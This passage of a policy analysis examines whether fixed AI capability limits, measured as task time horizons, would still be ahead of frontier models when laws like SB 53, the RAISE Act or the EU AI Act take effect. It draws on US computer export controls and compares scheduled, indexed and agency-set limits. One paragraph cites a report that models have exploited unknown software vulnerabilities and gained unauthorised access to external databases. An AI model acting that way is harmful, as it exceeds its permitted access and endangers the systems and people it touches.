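| EU Digital Omnibus | Nov 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 8 | Fast for the EU, with a fixed deadline |
| SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 12 | Normal for a California bill that passes in its first year |
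| RAISE Act | 27 Mar 2025 | 19 Dec 2025, amended 27 Mar 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2027 | 21 | Slowed by a renegotiation after passage |
| SB 1047 followed by SB 53 | Feb 2024 | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2026 | 23 | A better guide for a contested new idea |
| Economically significant US rules | Listing in the agenda | Final rule | – | – | 30 | Average of many rules, from a 2016 study |
| GAO's 16 US rules | Initiation | Final rule | – | – | 51 (median 41) | Small sample of four agencies, 2006–2008 |
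| EU AI Act, compute threshold | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 51 | A large new statute; the threshold itself took 20 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Dec 2027 | 79 | Lengthened by the postponement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | 1 Aug 2024 | 2 Aug 2028 | 87 | The slowest case, also postponed |

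## Would a fixed limit still lie ahead of AI systems when it took effect?

A fixed limit would still lie ahead only if legislators set it far above the frontier. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 4 months, the limit must be set at more than 8 times the frontier for a law with a 12-month lead time, and more than 64 times for one with a 24-month lead time. If a legislator had begun drafting a one-hour or workday limit in February 2025, when the frontier was about an hour, AI systems would have passed it within a year. The limit would then be out of date if it was meant to single out the most advanced systems, but it could still be right, though late, if it was meant to mark a dangerous level of ability.

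### How much headroom a law needs

A limit's headroom is the limit divided by the frontier horizon at the time of drafting. A workday limit has a headroom of 8 when the frontier is at one hour and 2 when it is at four hours. Over a lead time of T months, a frontier that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D). The limit is therefore uncrossed on its first day only if

L/H₀ > 2^(T/D)

where L is the limit and H₀ is the frontier horizon at drafting. Rearranging this gives D × log₂(L/H₀), the longest lead time a limit can survive.

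| Lead time | Example | Headroom needed, fast trend | Headroom needed, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | White House accord | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | SB 53 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | SB 1047 followed by SB 53 (23 months) | 64 | 11 |
| 30 months | Average economically significant US rule | 180 | 20 |
| 39 months | EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 860 | 48 |
| 51 months | EU AI Act, proposal to compute threshold | 6,900 | 160 |

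Delays multiply the headroom a limit needs. On the fast trend, a six-month delay, like the RAISE Act's wait to reach New York's governor, multiplies it by 2.8.

The limit needed also depends on the doubling time, which is uncertain. At the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, a law taking effect in 12 months would need a limit 10 times the current time horizon to still lie ahead of AI systems. Across their 95% interval, that multiple ranges from 5.5 to 53, and for a law taking effect in 24 months it ranges from 30 to about 2,800. A drafter would also have to allow for the age of the latest measurement, since METR's results can come out weeks after a model's release.

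If legislators chose a very high limit, it might be impossible to test whether a system had reached it. If the frontier starts at 40 hours and follows the fast trend, a law that takes effect after 24 months needs a limit above 2,560 hours, which is more than a workyear. A law that takes effect after 39 months needs one above 34,000 hours, or 17 workyears. Cotra doubts that many tasks even a workyear long exist.

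### A bill drafted in February 2025

Suppose a legislator began drafting a bill on 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. The table compares three possible limits with the actual record.

| Limit at 50% success | Headroom | Applies February 2026 (12 months) | Applies February 2027 (24 months) | Applies May 2028 (39 months) |
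|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | Crossed at drafting | Crossed at drafting | Crossed at drafting |
| Workday | 8 | Crossed about 3 weeks before | Crossed a year before | Crossed 27 months before |
| Workweek | 40 | Uncrossed for about 6 more months | Crossed almost 6 months before | Crossed 20 months before |

Of the nine combinations, only the workweek limit with a 12-month lead time leaves every public model below the limit on the day it takes effect. The one-hour limit would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet even if the law had applied immediately.

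The workday limit had a headroom of 8, exactly what a limit needs to last 12 months under the fast trend, so a few weeks determined whether it would still be ahead of AI systems when the law applied. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three weeks before that date, and METR published its first estimate of the model's horizon only four days before. A workday limit in California's SB 53 would still have been ahead when that law took effect on 1 January 2026, because Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 5 hours 20 minutes. It would have stayed ahead for about five weeks.

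On the slow trend, a drafter would have expected the workday limit to last until nine months after a 12-month law took effect, and the workweek limit to last until more than a year after a 24-month law did. Neither limit lasted that long. The 39-month law would have been too late for a workweek limit even on the slow trend, which reaches 40 hours a few weeks before that law takes effect in May 2028.

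If growth had stopped in February 2025, no system would have reached the workday or workweek limit, however long the law took. The one-hour limit would still have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A stall that began today would make no difference to these limits, because systems have already passed all three. If growth had only slowed, with each doubling taking 20% longer than the one before, starting from 4 months, a law that took effect after 24 months would have needed a headroom of about 20 instead of 64. The workweek limit would still have been ahead of AI systems at that point.

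For a bill that someone starts drafting in December 2026, the projected crossing dates give the longest lead time each limit could survive.

| Limit still ahead | Longest lead time, fast trend | Longest lead time, slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| Workmonth, 50% success, METR's tasks | 5 months | 11 months |
| Workyear, 50% success, METR's tasks | 19 months | 36 months |
| Workweek, 80% success, METR's tasks | 6 months | 17 months |
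| Workday, 80% success, OpenAI's research work | 17 months | 32 months |
| Workweek, 80% success, OpenAI's research work | 27 months | 48 months |

On both trends, a law that took effect after 12 months would be too late for the workmonth limit but in time for the workyear limit. A law that took effect after 24 months would be in time for the workyear limit only on the slow trend. After 39 months, the only limit in the table not yet crossed would be the workweek limit on OpenAI's research work, and only on the slow trend. OpenAI's 80% horizon may be growing more slowly than either trend assumes, which would give lawmakers more time for the last two rows.

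### Does crossing a limit make it obsolete?

People who think a limit has failed once AI systems cross it can point to the products it would affect. A ban on systems with time horizons above a workday, applying from late February 2026, would have forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Opus 4.6 within weeks of its launch. By December it would cover the leading models of several companies. Legislators would probably face strong pressure to postpone such a ban, and officials would face strong pressure not to enforce it. The EU has already postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and the US government decided not to enforce its 2025 export rule on AI models, though both rules were milder than a ban.

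If crossing a limit only adds duties, the problem is workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The number above any fixed threshold also rises by more each year. *Certified Safe* (2024) estimated that training a model with the capabilities then found at 10^26 operations cost more than $150 million, and that this would fall to $1 million by 2028. Many more firms would then need approval, and regulators might approve models more slowly and less reliably.

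As developers learned to build long-horizon models cheaply, a time-horizon limit would have the same problem. It would avoid another problem that *Certified Safe* describes, in which better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capabilities while staying under a compute threshold.

These arguments assume that a limit exists to pick out a small group of unusual systems. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a compute threshold can cover only models above the current frontier, or also those at it. They read one provision of the EU AI Act as referring to the models at or above the frontier at any given time. They argue that if legislators had meant the frontier on a particular date, legislators would have named the date for legal certainty. On that reading, the Act's compute threshold can become obsolete, because the set of models it is meant to cover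 changes while the number stays fixed until the Commission updates it.

The opposing view is that the limit exists to restrict systems that cross it. If an eight-hour horizon lets a system do serious harm without supervision, that horizon is no less dangerous when ten products have it. Governments have banned widely used products before, including leaded petrol, usually with a phase-out period. On this view, a limit based on danger should move only when the evidence about danger changes.

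Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research is an example from 2026. Cotra recounts that Anthropic wrote in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and she did not argue that the threshold needed raising. Progress is measured against a fixed baseline. If Anthropic compared each year with the one before, a lasting doubling of speed would stop counting after a year.

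The danger-based view depends on the chosen number of hours marking a real danger, and there is little evidence for any particular number. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, although its public models had passed a time horizon of one workday months earlier. A ban at that horizon would therefore have covered models that an outside evaluator considered low-risk. But the risks are no longer hypothetical. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, notes that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Neither kind of harm corresponds to a particular time horizon.

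If AI systems cross a limit before it takes effect, the limit is obsolete only if it was meant to track the frontier. If it was meant to mark a danger, the law came late, and legislators have to decide what to do about systems already in use. They could give companies time to withdraw models or add safeguards. That would not help with models whose weights anyone can download, since developers cannot recall the copies.

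### The precedent of US export controls on computers

For decades, the United States has required a licence to export computers above a set performance limit to certain countries, because buyers could use them to design weapons or simulate nuclear tests. Officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limits changed. From 1996 the strictest ordinary limits applied to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and the table shows the limits for that group.

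| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 (general limit) | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 (general limit) | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |
| February 2006 | New limit in a different unit | – |

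Until 2000, military buyers had a lower limit, which was 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and rose to 6,500 under the July 1999 changes. The increases followed improvements in ordinary computers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) explained the rise to 85,000 as a response to "rapid technological advances in computing capability". By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

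GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions to the limit since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years, or a doubling about every ten months. The civilian limit, still 7,000 in July 1999, doubled about every six months from then until January 2002, roughly the pace of the slow trend in AI time horizons.

Congress made officials wait before some of these changes. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the group. The president could raise this level, but the new level did not take effect until six months after he justified it in a report to Congress. The report had to cover whether foreign companies sold similar computers, the computers' military uses, and how those uses would affect national security.

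The wait kept the notification level about one revision behind. President Clinton told Congress in July 1999 that the level would rise to 6,500. The wait ended around the start of February 2000, and on 1 February the administration announced a further rise to 12,500. That rise took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the administration announced another round of increases. The licence limit could change much faster, and GAO reported that the 28,000 limit of August 2000 took effect immediately.

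Officials also raised the limit while computers powerful enough to reach it were still scarce. The 2002 increase to 190,000 was based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. The forecast came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department did not formally study foreign availability. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002.

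The official justifications focused on which computers were for sale. GAO found that the president's December 2001 report, which justified the increase to 190,000, contained little analysis of military uses and did not properly assess the effect on national security. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the next report was also incomplete. Officials moved the limits to follow the market, even though the controls existed because of a danger. Supporters of danger-based limits would call that the mistake to avoid, while critics of fixed limits would call it inevitable once the products were common.

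Outdated limits also took up inspectors' time. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official told Congress that about 700 checks on exported computers were overdue, and that some were for machines no longer advanced enough to warrant export controls.

MTOPS also became outdated as a measure. Buyers could link several permitted computers to exceed the limit, although the Departments of State and Defense disagreed about how well linked machines could replace a single powerful one. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Defense Science Board all recommended dropping MTOPS. A time-horizon limit has a similar weakness, because a better scaffold could take a permitted model past it.

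Removing the controls was harder than raising the limits. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending them but said that the 1998 act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that act's provisions. Some supporters of MTOPS thought an imperfect measure was better than none and valued having one standard for every type of computer. In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, a measure based on trillions of operations per second.

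The export limits affected only sales to certain countries, so Americans could buy any computer they liked. About 3% of US exports of computers and components went to China in 2004. A domestic limit on AI systems would affect far more customers, and the pressure to raise it would probably be greater.

### Limits that move

Legislators could include an increase in the limit in the law, tie the limit to frontier AI systems, or let an agency update it. Each option would change when AI systems cross the limit in the bill drafted in February 2025.

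**A fixed schedule.** The law could say that the limit doubles every S months from the date of drafting. The frontier then catches up more slowly, and the time to the crossing is

log₂(L/H₀) / (1/D − 1/S)

as long as D is shorter than S. If the limit doubles every 7 months and the frontier every 4, AI systems cross what began as a workday limit after 28 months, in June 2027, instead of after 12. The limit would by then have risen to 128 hours. What began as a workweek limit lasts until April 2029 instead of December 2026.

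A schedule gives companies the most certainty of the three, because anyone can work out the limit for any future date. It also lets legislators vote on every number. But it writes a growth forecast into law. If AI progress stalled, the limit would still be 11 times higher after two years, even though the danger had not changed.

The law could index the limit to the frontier by setting it each February at eight times the longest horizon measured so far. From February 2025 the limit would have been eight hours, which Opus 4.6 passed a few weeks before the first reset. That reset would have raised the limit to about 96 hours. On the fast trend, frontier systems would reach that limit in early February 2027, just before the next reset. Under this rule the lead time hardly matters, because the limit is always based on recent measurements.

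An indexed limit of this kind restricts how fast ability grows. Companies would cross it only if the frontier grew more than eightfold between resets, so a system of any ability could be legal if the frontier got there gradually. Companies would not know the limit more than a year ahead. Each company's new record would also raise the limit for its competitors, so the industry would effectively set its own rule. Whoever measured the frontier would have great influence over the limit, and for much of 2026 METR had no reliable way to measure time horizons as long as a workweek.

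A regulator could change the number without a new statute, though many procedures are too slow to keep up. An average US rule takes 30 months, so on the fast trend its limit would have to start at about 180 times the current time horizon to still lie ahead of AI systems when it took effect. That is far more headroom than a new California statute needs. The US took 12 months to revise its chip limits, a pace that requires a headroom of 8 times. An EU delegated act would take four to seven months after drafting and would need a limit 2 to 3.4 times the current horizon.

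Even under the EU procedure, an update would have taken effect after AI systems passed the workday limit if officials had waited for clear warning. An update that began when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 would have taken effect between late March and late June 2026, about two to five months after Opus 4.6 passed the limit. To act in time, an agency would have to rely on forecasts, and the Itanium case shows how industry forecasts can mislead officials.

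Letting an agency update the limit gives companies less certainty, because the limit can change at any time, and gives elected legislators less control. A waiting period restores some of that control but requires more headroom. On the fast trend, a six-month wait like the one Congress imposed multiplies the headroom needed by 2.8, and a two-month wait multiplies it by 1.4. GAO's findings suggest that a wait may achieve little by itself, since administrations raised the computer limits in 2002 and 2006 without the full analysis the law required.

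A legislature can at least tell an agency to consider danger as well as the market. *Trust but Verify* describes the difficulty of regulating before the evidence is in. Acting too early can lock in ineffective rules, and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose evidence about their models, which governments can check and use in later rules. A legislature could do the same for time horizons by requiring companies to measure and report them now, and setting the limit later. A reporting duty that covered every frontier model would not have to be set above what current systems can do, because it would apply to models on either side of a limit.
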